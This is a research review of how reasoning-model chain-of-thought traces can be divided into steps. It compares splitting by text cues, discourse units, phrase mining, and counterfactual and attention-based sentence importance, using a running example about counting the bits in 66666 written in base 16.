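# Natural units of reasoning in chain-of-thought: what model internals show about where steps begin and end

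## Why reasoning traces need a unit of analysis

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long passage of working, called a chain-of-thought or trace, before it answers a question. Traces can run to thousands of words, and people who study them usually divide them into parts. They need to do this to find where the arithmetic went wrong, to grade the working along with the answer, or to check whether a model has written down a plan to do harm. A *unit* is any stretch of the trace that someone treats as one part. A *boundary* is the position where one unit ends and the next begins, a *segmentation* is a complete set of boundaries for a trace, and a *step* is a unit as a human reader would mark it.

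Researchers usually split reasoning traces at full stops or line breaks, which are easy to find with code. Nobody has settled whether the model's internal computation divides at those places. Some researchers use the steps as written. Others look for sentences that change the answer when replaced, chunks that begin at a decision point, or long phases in the model's internal state. The computation may also be continuous, with no such parts. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping traces early to save computation, reviews the divisions in use, from single tokens to paragraphs to segments that another language model proposes, and reports no consensus on what a reasoning step is.

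### How a model generates a trace

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model takes in a sequence of tokens and puts out new ones, one at a time. Each run through the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A reasoning trace is the text added as this loop repeats, up to a marker that closes the reasoning. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different traces.

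Within a forward pass the text goes through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has its own vector, a long list of numbers known as a hidden state, and the hidden states taken together are the model's activations. Two kinds of component update them. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process information at one token's position, and attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer holds several attention heads, and each head sets how much a token draws on every earlier token. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, write the update for token *i* as a sum:

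yᵢ = xᵢ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector from the layer below, aᵢ is the combined output of the attention heads and mᵢ is the output of the MLP. Through one head, an earlier token *j* contributes αᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a transformed copy of token *j*'s vector and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the share of that head's attention that goes from *i* to *j*.

To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) labelled the sentences of mathematical traces by function, such as planning, recalling a fact or computing, and trained a probe on the last layer of a 14-billion-parameter model to predict the labels. The probe scored 0.71 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every category equally and has a maximum of 1. A good score means that the activations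 contain the information in an easily readable form, but a probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

### From one token to thousands

Most tools for looking inside language models explain one forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, build graphs that trace a single output word back through the model. After the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph for "Austin" passes through an internal representation of Texas. Even for single words, they got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Reasoning traces are much longer. The twenty that Bogdan and colleagues analysed averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Making a graph for every token in a trace of that length would produce about four thousand graphs, which together would still not explain why the model dropped one approach and took up another.

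Explaining a trace token by token would also take a lot of computation. Attribution methods score how much each earlier token contributed to one output token, so a passage of M tokens takes M separate runs. Pan and colleagues report that one classic method takes more than ten hours for a 5,000-token output. When they had a model retrieve several items scattered through a long document and write a trace before answering, over 90% of the attribution went to the trace. The method ranked 26% of the relevant document tokens in its top tenth when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it wrote a trace first. An answer draws on the reasoning just above it, which draws on earlier reasoning, so an explanation that traces only direct contributions mostly picks out the last few lines.

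They address this by explaining a whole span of tokens at once. The vector vⱼ is the same for every later token that attends to it, so token *j*'s total contribution to a span S through one head is vⱼ multiplied by the sum of the weights αᵢⱼ over all *i* in S. They report that this formula, combined with a procedure for tracing credit back through the trace, gives a speed-up of more than 130 times. But someone has to choose which tokens belong in S before the formula can be used.

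Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), who built the sentence-level methods, list five reasons why reasoning models are hard to interpret in their slides on *Thought Branches* for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The first four are about the computation: it is serially deep, it is random, its tokens are discrete, and nobody can differentiate through it. The fifth, "Unit of analysis?", is the only one with a question mark. The slides then recommend sentences, suggesting that they play the same role in a trace as intermediate activations do in a forward pass.

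*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) rejects individual neurons, attention heads and layers as the natural units of a neural network. They are easy to identify, but the network's representations do not line up with them. Sentences are also easy to identify in a reasoning trace, and they may similarly fail to match the steps of the model's reasoning. This is only an analogy, though, and sentences may turn out to be better units than neurons were.

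### One short trace, cut five ways

Bogdan and colleagues used this question for their case study: how many bits (binary digits) does the base-16 number 66666 have when written in base 2? Their model wrote 74 sentences before its answer settled. A much shorter trace, invented here for illustration, might read:

> The number 66666 has five digits in base 16. Each digit stands for four bits, so the total is 5 × 4 = 20. Wait, the first digit is a 6, and 6 in binary is 110.
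>
> So the leading digit needs only three bits, and the other four need 16. The answer is 19.

The answer is right. A 6 in the middle of the number becomes 0110, but at the front the leading zero drops out.

| Cut | Number of units | Example of a unit or a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Token | about 70, depending on the model's vocabulary | "digits" |
| Clause | 8 | "so the total is 5 × 4 = 20" |
| Sentence | 5 | "The answer is 19." |
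| Paragraph | 2 | boundary after "110" |
| Phase | perhaps 2 | boundary before "Wait" |

A phase is a run of consecutive units during which the activations follow one pattern of change. The text here is invented and has no recorded activations, so the last row can only be a guess. If the guess is right, splitting by paragraph and splitting by phase both give two units, but the boundaries differ because the paragraph break comes after the model has started to correct itself.

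Single tokens are awkward units because the same token can serve different functions. "16" is the base in the opening sentence and a count of bits near the end. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say they use sentences instead for this reason in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*. Bogdan and colleagues add that sentences often match the steps a language model identifies when asked, and that paragraphs are more likely to combine several steps.

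However, sentences also vary in how much reasoning they contain. In the real trace for this problem, one sentence is "So, the number is:", which contains no reasoning, while another a few lines later works out three consecutive powers of 16. *Global CoT Analysis*, a research post that compares many traces of the same problem, splits composite sentences into smaller "chunks" for this reason. It also divides traces much more coarsely, by strategy. For the 66666 problem, the two main strategies were converting to decimal and counting four bits per digit, and one trace switched between them four times. The researchers say they are not confident that either way of dividing traces is right.

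### Five tests for a natural unit

Calling a unit "natural" could mean at least five things:

- Its boundaries show in the activations after researchers have removed surface cues such as punctuation, position and stock words (the boundary test).
- The activations are more uniform inside it than across its edges (the uniformity test).
- Researchers can change it as a whole, and the change has a distinct effect on what follows (the replacement test).
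- Different methods find it, in different models (the agreement test).
- People mark it too (the reader test).

The boundary test includes a clause about surface cues because people can mistake them for reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines internal features that seem to mark reasoning. A feature that only detects a cue word can separate reasoning from ordinary text, and can even make the model produce that word more often, while carrying no information about the reasoning. In the paper's experiments, inserting associated tokens into text that contains no reasoning activates features, and paraphrasing real reasoning stops them from activating. In the running example, a probe that fires at "Wait" might be detecting a change of direction or only the word itself.

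An experiment in *ROM* (2026), a paper on models that keep reasoning after it has stopped being useful, illustrates the controls required. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish the 20 tokens before the point where productive reasoning turns redundant from the 20 tokens after it, using 61 responses to mathematics problems. Token position alone predicted the side no better than chance, while single words and word pairs predicted it with 63.4% accuracy. The hidden-state probe was still 84.6% accurate after the researchers subtracted what the wording could predict. This is decent evidence for one kind of boundary in one model, but the experiment did not test the edges of ordinary sentences.

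A unit such as a sentence can look uniform just because its tokens are close together. Lindsey and colleagues often saw the same feature active across many neighbouring tokens, and two tokens in the same sentence are on average closer together than two tokens in different sentences. A fair test therefore has to compare tokens within a unit with tokens on either side of its edge, using pairs that are the same number of tokens apart.

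Models repeat themselves, which complicates the replacement test. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Branches* that an idea removed at one sentence may reappear later, so they count how many interventions it takes to keep it out. In the real 66666 trace, the possibility of a leading zero comes up at sentence 12 and again at sentence 66, so deleting sentence 12 might well leave the idea in the trace.

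A unit can pass some of these tests and fail others. Replacing "Wait" with "So" in the short trace might well lead to a final answer of 20, which would satisfy the replacement test, yet no reader would call "Wait" a step. Most readers would call "The answer is 19." a step, but deleting it would change very little by that point. The activations might shift sharply at "Wait" and then keep drifting to the end, which would give a clear boundary but no uniform segment after it. Methods can also agree without supporting the choice of unit. The three methods in *Thought Anchors* all score sentences, so they can agree about which sentences matter but could not have agreed on some other unit.

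### The problem of presupposition

If a study averages the activations over each sentence before analysing them, it loses any changes within a sentence. If the activations in the running example jumped at "so the total is", halfway through the second sentence, the average would blend the two halves and hide the jump. Averaging can also make a steady change look like a sudden one. If a quantity rises by one with each token, from 1 to 20 across two ten-token sentences, the averages are 5.5 and 15.5, which looks like a jump at the full stop.

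*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) is probably the clearest case. Venhoff and colleagues average token activations within each sentence, then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few learned features, to sort the sentences into types of reasoning. They present unsupervised methods as a way to find patterns "without imposing pre-existing assumptions about how models reason". The types were not specified in advance, but the division into sentences was. When they retrained one autoencoder five times from different random starting points, an average of 93.3% of its features matched between runs. Every run used the same sentence averages, though, so this stability is not evidence that sentences are the right unit. To justify using sentences, they cite earlier findings that individual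 sentences perform distinct functions, including those in *Thought Anchors*, which also started from sentences.

Other designs build in the assumption at a different point. Zhang and colleagues split each response at a delimiter symbol and use the hidden state of that token to represent the whole step. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reads activations only at the token just before each "Step" marker, and shows that a simple classifier can tell the later steps apart almost perfectly in the deeper layers. It does not measure activations between markers. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) explicitly states that it assumes sentences are the basic units.

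A reader of the forum version of Bogdan and Macar's *Thought Anchors* asked them how they had learned that the attention patterns corresponded to sentences. They replied that this was "an assumption baked into the analysis". They mentioned some results in which tokens of the same sentence received more similar attention than tokens of different sentences, but said they had nothing more formal to report. Those results bear on the uniformity test, but they are weak support because they don't control for the distance between tokens.

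The sentence-level findings can still hold, because a study can show that one sentence matters more than another without showing that the model's reasoning is divided into sentences. To test how it is divided, researchers can sample at intervals that ignore the text, as *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) does by recording hidden states every ten tokens. This limits resolution, since ten tokens is most of a short sentence and the running example would yield about seven readings. Researchers can also keep the analysis fixed and change how the trace is split. *Global CoT Analysis* did this for one task, predicting from a partial trace how often the model would reach the right answer, and its predictions were about equally good with sentences and with the finer chunks.

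## Steps as the text marks them: lines, sentences and discourse units

The simplest view is that a model marks its steps in the text, so nobody needs to look inside it to find them. The model writes its own full stops and blank lines, and everything it writes afterwards depends on them. Models also learned to write from human text, where people tend to start a new sentence or paragraph when they have something new to say. *TRACES* reports that DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and GPT models all put blank lines between thoughts without being told to.

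How the network works gives this view some further support. Apart from rounding errors, a model always computes the same activations from the same tokens, so it must be possible in principle to work out any boundary in the activations from the text. However, the boundary need not fall at a full stop or a blank line.

Language models standing in for human readers also usually agree on the function of a step cut at blank lines. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) had three models sort such steps into six functions, such as planning, deduction and backtracking. At least two of the three agreed on 95% to 99% of the steps, depending on the dataset and the part of the trace. Random labelling would produce this agreement about 44% of the time. This is decent evidence that a blank-line step usually has one recognisable function, but weaker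 evidence about where that function starts and stops, since half a deduction would also be labelled "deduction".

Splitting the text is also practical because it gives the same result every time and works on any model with a visible trace, including commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see.

### Four conventions and where they fail

Researchers mostly split traces at blank lines or between sentences, prompt the model to number its own steps, or ask a language model to split the trace afterwards. There is no agreed definition of a step, so *TRACES* uses blank lines, the most common choice in recent work.

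Splitting a trace at blank lines works badly on lists. If a trace converts 66666 to binary one digit at a time, writing "6 → 0110" five times with a blank line after each, the program counts five steps, though most readers would count one. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which uses panels of language models to find mistakes in traces, reports the same problem with code and multi-line algebra. It also reports that some models use single line breaks, so a whole page of reasoning can be counted as one step.

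Their fix is to split only where a blank line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This would keep the five conversions together and join a line like "So, the number is:" to the formula below it. It would still split the short invented trace about 66666 in the middle of the model's correction, because the blank line there follows a full stop.

A sentence can be too small to be a step. For example, a trace might read, "Suppose the first digit needs four bits. Then it is at least 8. But it is 6. So it needs fewer." These four sentences form one argument by contradiction, and a grader cannot sensibly mark the second right or wrong without the first. *TRACES* rejects sentences as the unit because a step in mathematics often takes several of them.

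Prompting a model to write "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, or to insert a special marker between thoughts, lets the model decide where steps begin and end. This uses extra tokens, and the model may place the boundaries badly because it wasn't trained for the task. A numbered trace might contain "Step 2: multiply 5 by 4 to get 20. Wait, the first digit is a 6, so the total is 19." The most interesting boundary in the trace, at "Wait", is then in the middle of Step 2. The instruction may also change the reasoning, since a model will probably write a more orderly trace if it has to number its steps.

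A language model that splits the trace afterwards can use context, unlike a fixed rule. But Wang and colleagues warn that it may place the boundaries differently on each run and may alter the text while copying it out. If it changed "Wait, the first digit is a 6" to "The first digit is 6", it would delete "Wait", the best clue that the reasoning model had changed course. Altered text is also a problem for anyone studying activations, because the recorded hidden states belong to the original tokens and no longer line up with the text.

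In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński et al., 2026), a program first cuts the trace into fragments at line breaks and sentence ends. A language model then reads the trace and decides, at each gap between fragments, whether a new step begins. The model outputs only these decisions, so it cannot miscopy the text. It can join four short sentences into one step when they form a single argument, which a fixed rule cannot do. But it cannot place a boundary inside a sentence, so "Each digit stands for four bits, so the total is 5 × 4 = 20" stays in one piece.

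### How often a blank line marks a break

Hwang and colleagues train models on traces with the middle steps cut out, so they checked whether the blank lines between steps mark real boundaries. They took 200 blank lines from each of two public datasets, s1K-1.1 and OpenThoughts3, using ten from each of 20 traces. For each blank line, they compared about 35 tokens before it with about 35 tokens after it. As a control, they compared the start and end of the step before the blank line. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2) labelled each pair as a continuation or a transition, and the researchers used the majority label.

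| Dataset | Transition across a blank line | Transition inside a step |
|---|---|---|
| s1K-1.1 | 33.5% | 2.5% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 28.0% | 1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that blank lines are a reliable but inexact proxy for breaks in meaning. The rates imply that about 93% of the transitions in s1K-1.1, and about 97% in OpenThoughts3, fall at blank lines, so splitting there will miss few breaks. But at roughly seven blank lines in ten there is no break, and the model continues the same thought on a new line.

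The control may also undercount transitions inside steps. *TRACES* analyses traces from different models and problems, and its blank-line steps average between 28 and 46 tokens. A step of that length is too short to hold two separate 35-token spans. If the steps in Hwang and colleagues' sample were about as short, the judges were often comparing overlapping passages and would have found few transitions for that reason. The true rate inside steps could then be higher than 1% or 2.5%, though it would have to be much higher to match the rate at blank lines.

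Those step lengths also suggest that splitting at blank lines often gives nearly the same steps as splitting at sentences. The average blank-line step has 34 tokens for one 14-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, and the traces that Bogdan and colleagues analysed work out at about 29 tokens per sentence. Many "paragraphs" in a reasoning trace must therefore be a single sentence or a single line of algebra.

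False boundaries do less harm than missed ones if a later stage can merge steps, as Aichberger and colleagues' method does. They do more harm in a study of activations. If a model's hidden states shift sharply only at real transitions, a researcher who averages over all blank lines will see only about a third of the shift and may conclude that the boundary is weak. Likewise, a probe trained on blank lines will mostly detect things other than changes in the reasoning.

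### Clauses and the trees they form

Linguists usually split a document into elementary discourse units, which are roughly clauses, then group neighbouring units into larger ones and label the role each one plays (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026, *Worth Their Weights?*). The most common framework for this is Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which William Mann and Sandra Thompson published in 1988. RST arranges a text as a tree. When two units join, usually one is central and the other, called its satellite, has a named relation to it, such as purpose or concession. In other relations, such as sequence, neither unit is central.

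RST starts from clauses because many of these relations hold inside a sentence. "Each digit stands for four bits, so the total is 5 × 4 = 20" contains a premise and a conclusion. Treating the sentence as the smallest unit hides the inference from one to the other. The example also goes wrong at that inference, since the first clause is true and the second is false. A grader who scores whole sentences cannot record that difference.

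A tree also removes the need to choose a single size of unit. In a plausible tree for the short trace, the premise and conclusion about 20 bits would join first. "6 in binary is 110" would join "the leading digit needs only three bits", and everything from "Wait" onwards would attach to the first half as a correction. The tree would contain clauses nested inside arguments, and arguments nested inside something like phases. The paragraph break would not match any of the tree's larger divisions, because it falls between two clauses that belong together.

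Programs are now very good at finding the clauses. Gessler and Zeldes tested several on newspaper articles and on a collection covering sixteen written and spoken genres. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are right with the share of true boundaries found. The maximum is 100.

| System | Newspaper articles | Mixed genres |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B, fine-tuned | 98.2 | 95.9 |
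| Ettin 1B, a small text encoder, fine-tuned | 96.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, prompted, output format enforced | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted, output format not enforced | 66.3 | 60.2 |

Fine-tuning here means further training on texts that linguists have already divided. A one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned this way beats a prompted model hundreds of times its size. DeepSeek's scores are low partly because a document with no usable output counts as zero. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about prompting a large model to segment reasoning traces, because even on newspaper prose a prompted model makes several times as many errors as a fine-tuned one.

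*BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025), a benchmark of how well language models understand discourse, leaves out segmentation because researchers widely consider it nearly solved, at about 90% F1. Reasoning models tested on the benchmark still struggle to name the relation between two units. Gessler and Zeldes's best system on newspaper text scores 98.2 for finding the units but only 55.1 for the full tree with its relations. Finding the clauses is much easier than working out how they fit together, and a "step" in the ordinary sense is usually a group of clauses.

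None of these tests used reasoning traces. Traces are full of equations, half-sentences and restarts, and it is unclear whether "5 × 4 = 20" should count as a clause. Speech also has restarts, and the fine-tuned Qwen model scored almost as well on spoken texts (95.4) as on written ones (96.2), which is mildly encouraging. The systems differ most at boundaries inside a sentence with no punctuation before them. In the newspaper articles, the large fine-tuned models found 97% to 98% of these boundaries, and the smaller encoders found about 93%. Segmenters trained this way would probably do well on the wordy parts of a trace and less predictably on the algebra. The ReasoningFlow scheme applies a related idea to reasoning traces by labelling their semantic structure.

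### Learning the units from the wording

RST brings its categories from linguistics. Two groups have instead tried to let the units emerge from the traces, using only the text.

In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks. They based their method on the idea that models begin a new move with a stock opening, such as "let me check" or "wait let me". They took the first three words of every sentence and kept those openings that appeared in at least 100 traces, spanned at least three benchmarks, and contained only words among the 2,000 most common in the collection. The last condition removes phrases like "the double bond", which are frequent in chemistry but don't mark a new move. Each of the 5,464 remaining openings starts a new span wherever it occurs, and the span continues, often over several sentences, until the next such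 opening.

They then grouped the openings by meaning into seven "operators":

| Operator | Typical opening |
|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think" |
| Grounding | "the question is" |
| Constraining | "now we need" |
| Inferring | "so the answer" |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps" |
| Qualifying | "but the problem" |
| Backtracking | "wait no" |

All seven operators appear in every model and benchmark. To check them, the researchers gave three language models the operators' names, descriptions and typical openings, and asked them to label 350 spans. Their labels matched the method's 70% to 76% of the time, compared with the 14% expected from guessing.

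This figure doesn't show that the boundaries are right, because the judges received spans that the method had already cut. They could say what kind of span each was but not whether it started in the right place. Even the labelling was partly matching, since the judges had a list of typical openings and every span begins with an opening of that sort. The researchers also used one of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose the number of operators. They tried six to eleven groups and kept seven because that judge agreed best with that grouping.

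The spans help predict whether an answer is right, which is better evidence that they carry information. Given only the sequences of operators from two attempts at the same problem, one right and one wrong, a small network ranks the right one higher about 70% of the time. Chance is 50%, and counting the spans that begin with "wait" gets 60%. So the order and mix of operators are informative beyond the most obvious cue word. This doesn't test the boundaries, because a sequence of labelled sentences might predict just as well.

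Lee and colleagues call sentences arbitrary units, but their boundaries all fall at the start of a sentence. They list as a limitation that the method cannot label a span that begins mid-sentence. In the running example, the method would probably start a span at "The answer is" and might start one at "Wait, the first", but it could not separate the premise about four bits from the conclusion about 20.

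They also checked whether a stock opening means the reasoning has really changed direction. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify 1,294 backtracking events in traces on graduate-level science questions. In 85.4% of them, the reasoning model was only rechecking a calculation or a single claim. It reopened one part of the problem in 12.8% and abandoned its strategy in 1.6%. "Wait" therefore usually marks a small check, and treating each one as the start of a new phase would produce far too many phases.

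The second attempt came from work on shortening traces. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) used byte-pair encoding, the standard procedure for building a model's vocabulary. It starts from small pieces of text and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, but normally not across a space. Zhao and colleagues removed that restriction and ran the procedure on models' own reasoning traces, so that whole phrases such as "Wait, hold on" became single vocabulary items, or supertokens. They kept the 250 most frequent and trained the models to use them, which shortened traces by 8.1% on average.

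A phrase that a model nearly always completes in the same way is arguably a unit. To test this, the researchers measured how uncertain the model was about each token. Compared with tokens outside any supertoken, the later tokens of two-token phrases were 33% less uncertain, and those of phrases with 16 or more tokens were 79% less uncertain. Three-token phrases showed no such drop. The phrases are also fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the procedure on 200,000 traces they had set aside, 81 of the original top 100 phrases were in the new top 100.

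Zhao and colleagues then used keyword rules to sort the supertokens into nine categories. These include backtracking, verification, hedging and strategy shifts, and they look a lot like the ReasonOps operators. Most of the agreement probably comes from the researchers' filter, so it is weak evidence that the two methods independently found the same units. With no restrictions, the procedure joined words across clause boundaries and ran digits together, so the researchers allowed only four patterns, among them phrases that start with a capital letter and phrases that start with a comma. They had to set the clause boundaries by hand because merging by frequency alone did not find them. Zhao and colleagues also say that plain string matching on the raw text could find similar categories.

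Supertokens have one advantage over ReasonOps, which is that they can begin with a comma. This means ", so" can be a supertoken, and in the running example it falls exactly where the conclusion about 20 bits begins. But supertokens cover only about 15% of the tokens in a trace. They mark signpost phrases like this one and don't divide the arithmetic between them.

Both methods rely on explicit phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me try", so they miss a change of approach that has no such phrase and record a move when the model writes "Wait" out of habit. Habit seems to account for much of this wording. Lee and colleagues could identify which of the 12 models had written a trace 80% of the time from its operator patterns and the wording of the openings, compared with 8% by guessing. A segmentation based on stock phrases therefore partly reflects each model's writing style, which makes it risky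 to compare step counts between models.

### Does the exact cut matter?

The choice between these units may make little difference for some purposes. In the study that pooled many traces of the same prompt, sentences and smaller chunks gave about equally good predictions of how a partial trace would turn out. The researchers generated 1,000 traces per prompt, cut them up, and grouped pieces that meant the same thing, such as "1+2=3" and "2+1=3". Each trace became a path through these groups. For each partial trace, they found the 20 complete traces whose paths matched it best and took a weighted average of how often those were right. They checked the prediction by having the model finish the same partial trace 150 times.

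Across six test puzzles, grouping the pieces by meaning mattered far more than their size. Comparing the pieces directly, without grouping them, gave worse predictions than guessing 50% every time, whether the pieces were sentences or chunks.

This is somewhat reassuring for people who split at sentences because it is easy. But none of the methods predicted very well, and a crude task may not show the difference between a good split and a mediocre one. Grouping also hides splitting errors, since a sentence that combines two ideas can still match a sentence in another trace that combines the same two. Those errors are not hidden in a study that reads activations at the boundary, because a boundary that is off by a few tokens means reading the wrong hidden state.

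## The sentence as the unit that changes the answer

Researchers can identify units of reasoning by their effects rather than their wording. They replace one part of a trace, have the model continue from there, and see whether the final answer changes. Bogdan and colleagues built *Thought Anchors* on this idea, using the term "thought anchors" for sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of the trace.

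Bogdan and Macar chose sentences as a compromise between tokens, which are usually too small to interpret alone, and paragraphs, which tend to merge several steps. In the forum version of the paper, they add that traces have 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and that a sentence often states a single proposition. They call sentences "a reasonable starting point" and think better ways of dividing a trace may be found.

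Sentences are appealing in large part because analyzing them takes less computation than analyzing tokens. The paper's main method generates 100 new continuations for every unit, so a trace of average length requires about 14,400 continuations if the units are sentences and about 420,800 if they are tokens.

### Replacing a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open reasoning model, and ten problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They picked problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. This choice matters because if the model always reached the same answer, replacing a sentence could not change it, and every sentence would score zero. For each problem they took one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, which gave 20 traces.

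They score a sentence S in four steps:

1. They cut the trace just before S and generate 100 continuations. Each starts with some new sentence T and runs to a final answer.
2. They cut the trace just after S and generate 100 continuations from there.
3. They discard continuations from the first set in which T means much the same as S.
4. They compare the final answers in the two sets.

The third step relies on an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. T counts as different if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below 0.8, the median for all such pairs in the data. The resulting score is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

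importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution of final answers when a sentence with a different meaning replaces S, and p(A) is the distribution when S stays. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)) over all answers a.

Suppose that without some sentence, 70% of continuations about the number 66666 end in "20" and 30% in "19". With the sentence, 10% end in "20" and 90% in "19". The importance is then

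0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) ≈ 1.36 − 0.33 = 1.03 nats.

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Two identical distributions score 0. A sentence that moved the split from 70/30 to 65/35 would score about 0.006, so the measure strongly favours large shifts. It also has no sign, so a sentence that makes the correct answer more likely can get the same score as one that makes it less likely.

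In the real trace for this problem, expected accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model settles on 5 × 4 = 20. It jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead. No other sentence in the trace has a higher score.

The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote when the researchers resampled this position. Two led to the right answer, and one of those was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first...", which is the same plan as the original. If the embedding filter let such sentences through, the plan's true importance is higher than its measured importance. The paper also lists "Let me think. The first digit is 6, which in binary is 0110." as one of the five replacements, although it is two sentences.

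Across all 20 traces, planning sentences and "uncertainty management" sentences, which include backtracking, had the highest counterfactual importance of the common types. Sentences that recall facts or compute scored lower, although computations are the most common type and make up about a third of all sentences. The researchers repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found the same pattern.

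The scores for computations are also the least certain. When the model is about to multiply 6 by 65,536, it writes nearly the same sentence every time, so few replacements pass the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten are left. Position may also affect the scores, because a sentence near the end of a trace has less reasoning after it to change.

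### Making the model answer early

An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the trace before and after it and make the model answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues appended the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and sampled 100 answers at each position. With this method, sentences containing computations had the largest effect.

The 66666 trace shows how the two methods can disagree. At sentence 13, the model has proposed a conversion to decimal but hasn't done it. If it is forced to answer there, it can only use the reasoning that led to 20, so the proposal seems to have no effect. If it continues instead, it does the conversion and usually gets 19. Sentence 41, which calculates 18 + 1 = 19, is probably the reverse case. It would change a forced answer a great deal, but by then the model was very likely to reach 19 whatever it wrote there.

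A forced answer therefore measures what the text so far already supports, while resampling measures what the text leads to. Resampling better explains why a trace reached the answer it did. But the difference is a problem for drawing step boundaries where the answer changes, because forced answers would put many of the boundaries around calculations, while resampling would put them around plans.

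### Sentences that later text attends to

The second method in *Thought Anchors* uses attention. Bogdan and colleagues guessed that later sentences draw heavily on important ones, and that certain attention heads might specialise in this.

For each head, they started with a table of how much every token attends to every earlier token. They averaged the entries for each pair of sentences to get a smaller table of attention between sentences. Then they averaged down each column to give each sentence a score for how much attention it receives from later ones. They left out sentences fewer than four places away, since nearby text always gets a lot of attention.

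Some heads spread their attention fairly evenly, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. The researchers measured this difference with kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest, and they call the heads with high kurtosis "receiver heads". These heads attend most to planning, uncertainty management and self-checking sentences, and very little to computations.

Receiver heads seem to be useful, though the evidence is modest. The model normally solved 64% of a set of 32 problems. When the researchers disabled the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis, out of 1,920, accuracy fell to 28%. Disabling 512 other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37%. When they disabled 256 heads, the gap between the two groups was only four points, well within the margin of error. The researchers also ran the traces through the base model, which had no reasoning training. Receiver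 heads gave the most attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model, but there was no such difference for the Llama model.

Using these scores to find units has two problems. First, attention to a sentence depends partly on its position, because later text divides its attention among more earlier sentences and sentences near the end are closer on average to everything that follows. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their exploratory checks did not overturn any finding. Second, averaging hides whether a head attends to all of sentence 13 or only to its full stop, which is one reason later studies measure attention token by token.

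The case study contains a result that points to units larger than sentences. In the 66666 trace, Bogdan and Macar report that sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64 all receive high attention from receiver heads. The paper uses these peaks to divide part of the trace into chunks:

| Sentences | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 13–19 | sets up a formula for converting to decimal |
| 20–33 | computes it |
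| 34–41 | works out the number of bits |
| 42–45 | notices the conflict with the earlier answer |
| 46–58 | rechecks the decimal value |
| 59–62 | rechecks the number of bits |

These chunks are 4 to 14 sentences long, and most readers would probably accept them as steps. This is some evidence that attention reflects structure larger than the sentence. But the evidence comes from one trace, and the researchers decided where to divide the chunks by reading the text alongside the peaks. A peak can show that a sentence matters to later text, but not where that sentence's chunk ends.

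### Blocking attention to a sentence

High attention doesn't prove influence, so in the third method Bogdan and colleagues block all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and rerun the model on the rest of the trace. For each later token, they calculate the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. They then average the logarithm of this divergence over the tokens of each later sentence to get a score for every pair of sentences.

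These scores are meant to capture direct effects only. Resampling can also link pairs of sentences, by measuring how much keeping one raises the chance that something like the other appears later, but it mixes direct and indirect effects. One problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. Sentence 63 of the trace gives the difference as 89, and sentence 64 is a comment that this seems large. Sentence 63 raises the chance of each of five later checks by 16 to 28 percentage points, and sentence 64 raises it by 25 to 32. Sentence 63 also makes sentence 64 more likely, so some of its influence probably passes through sentence 64. Since both lead to the same five checks, the two sentences could equally be one unit.

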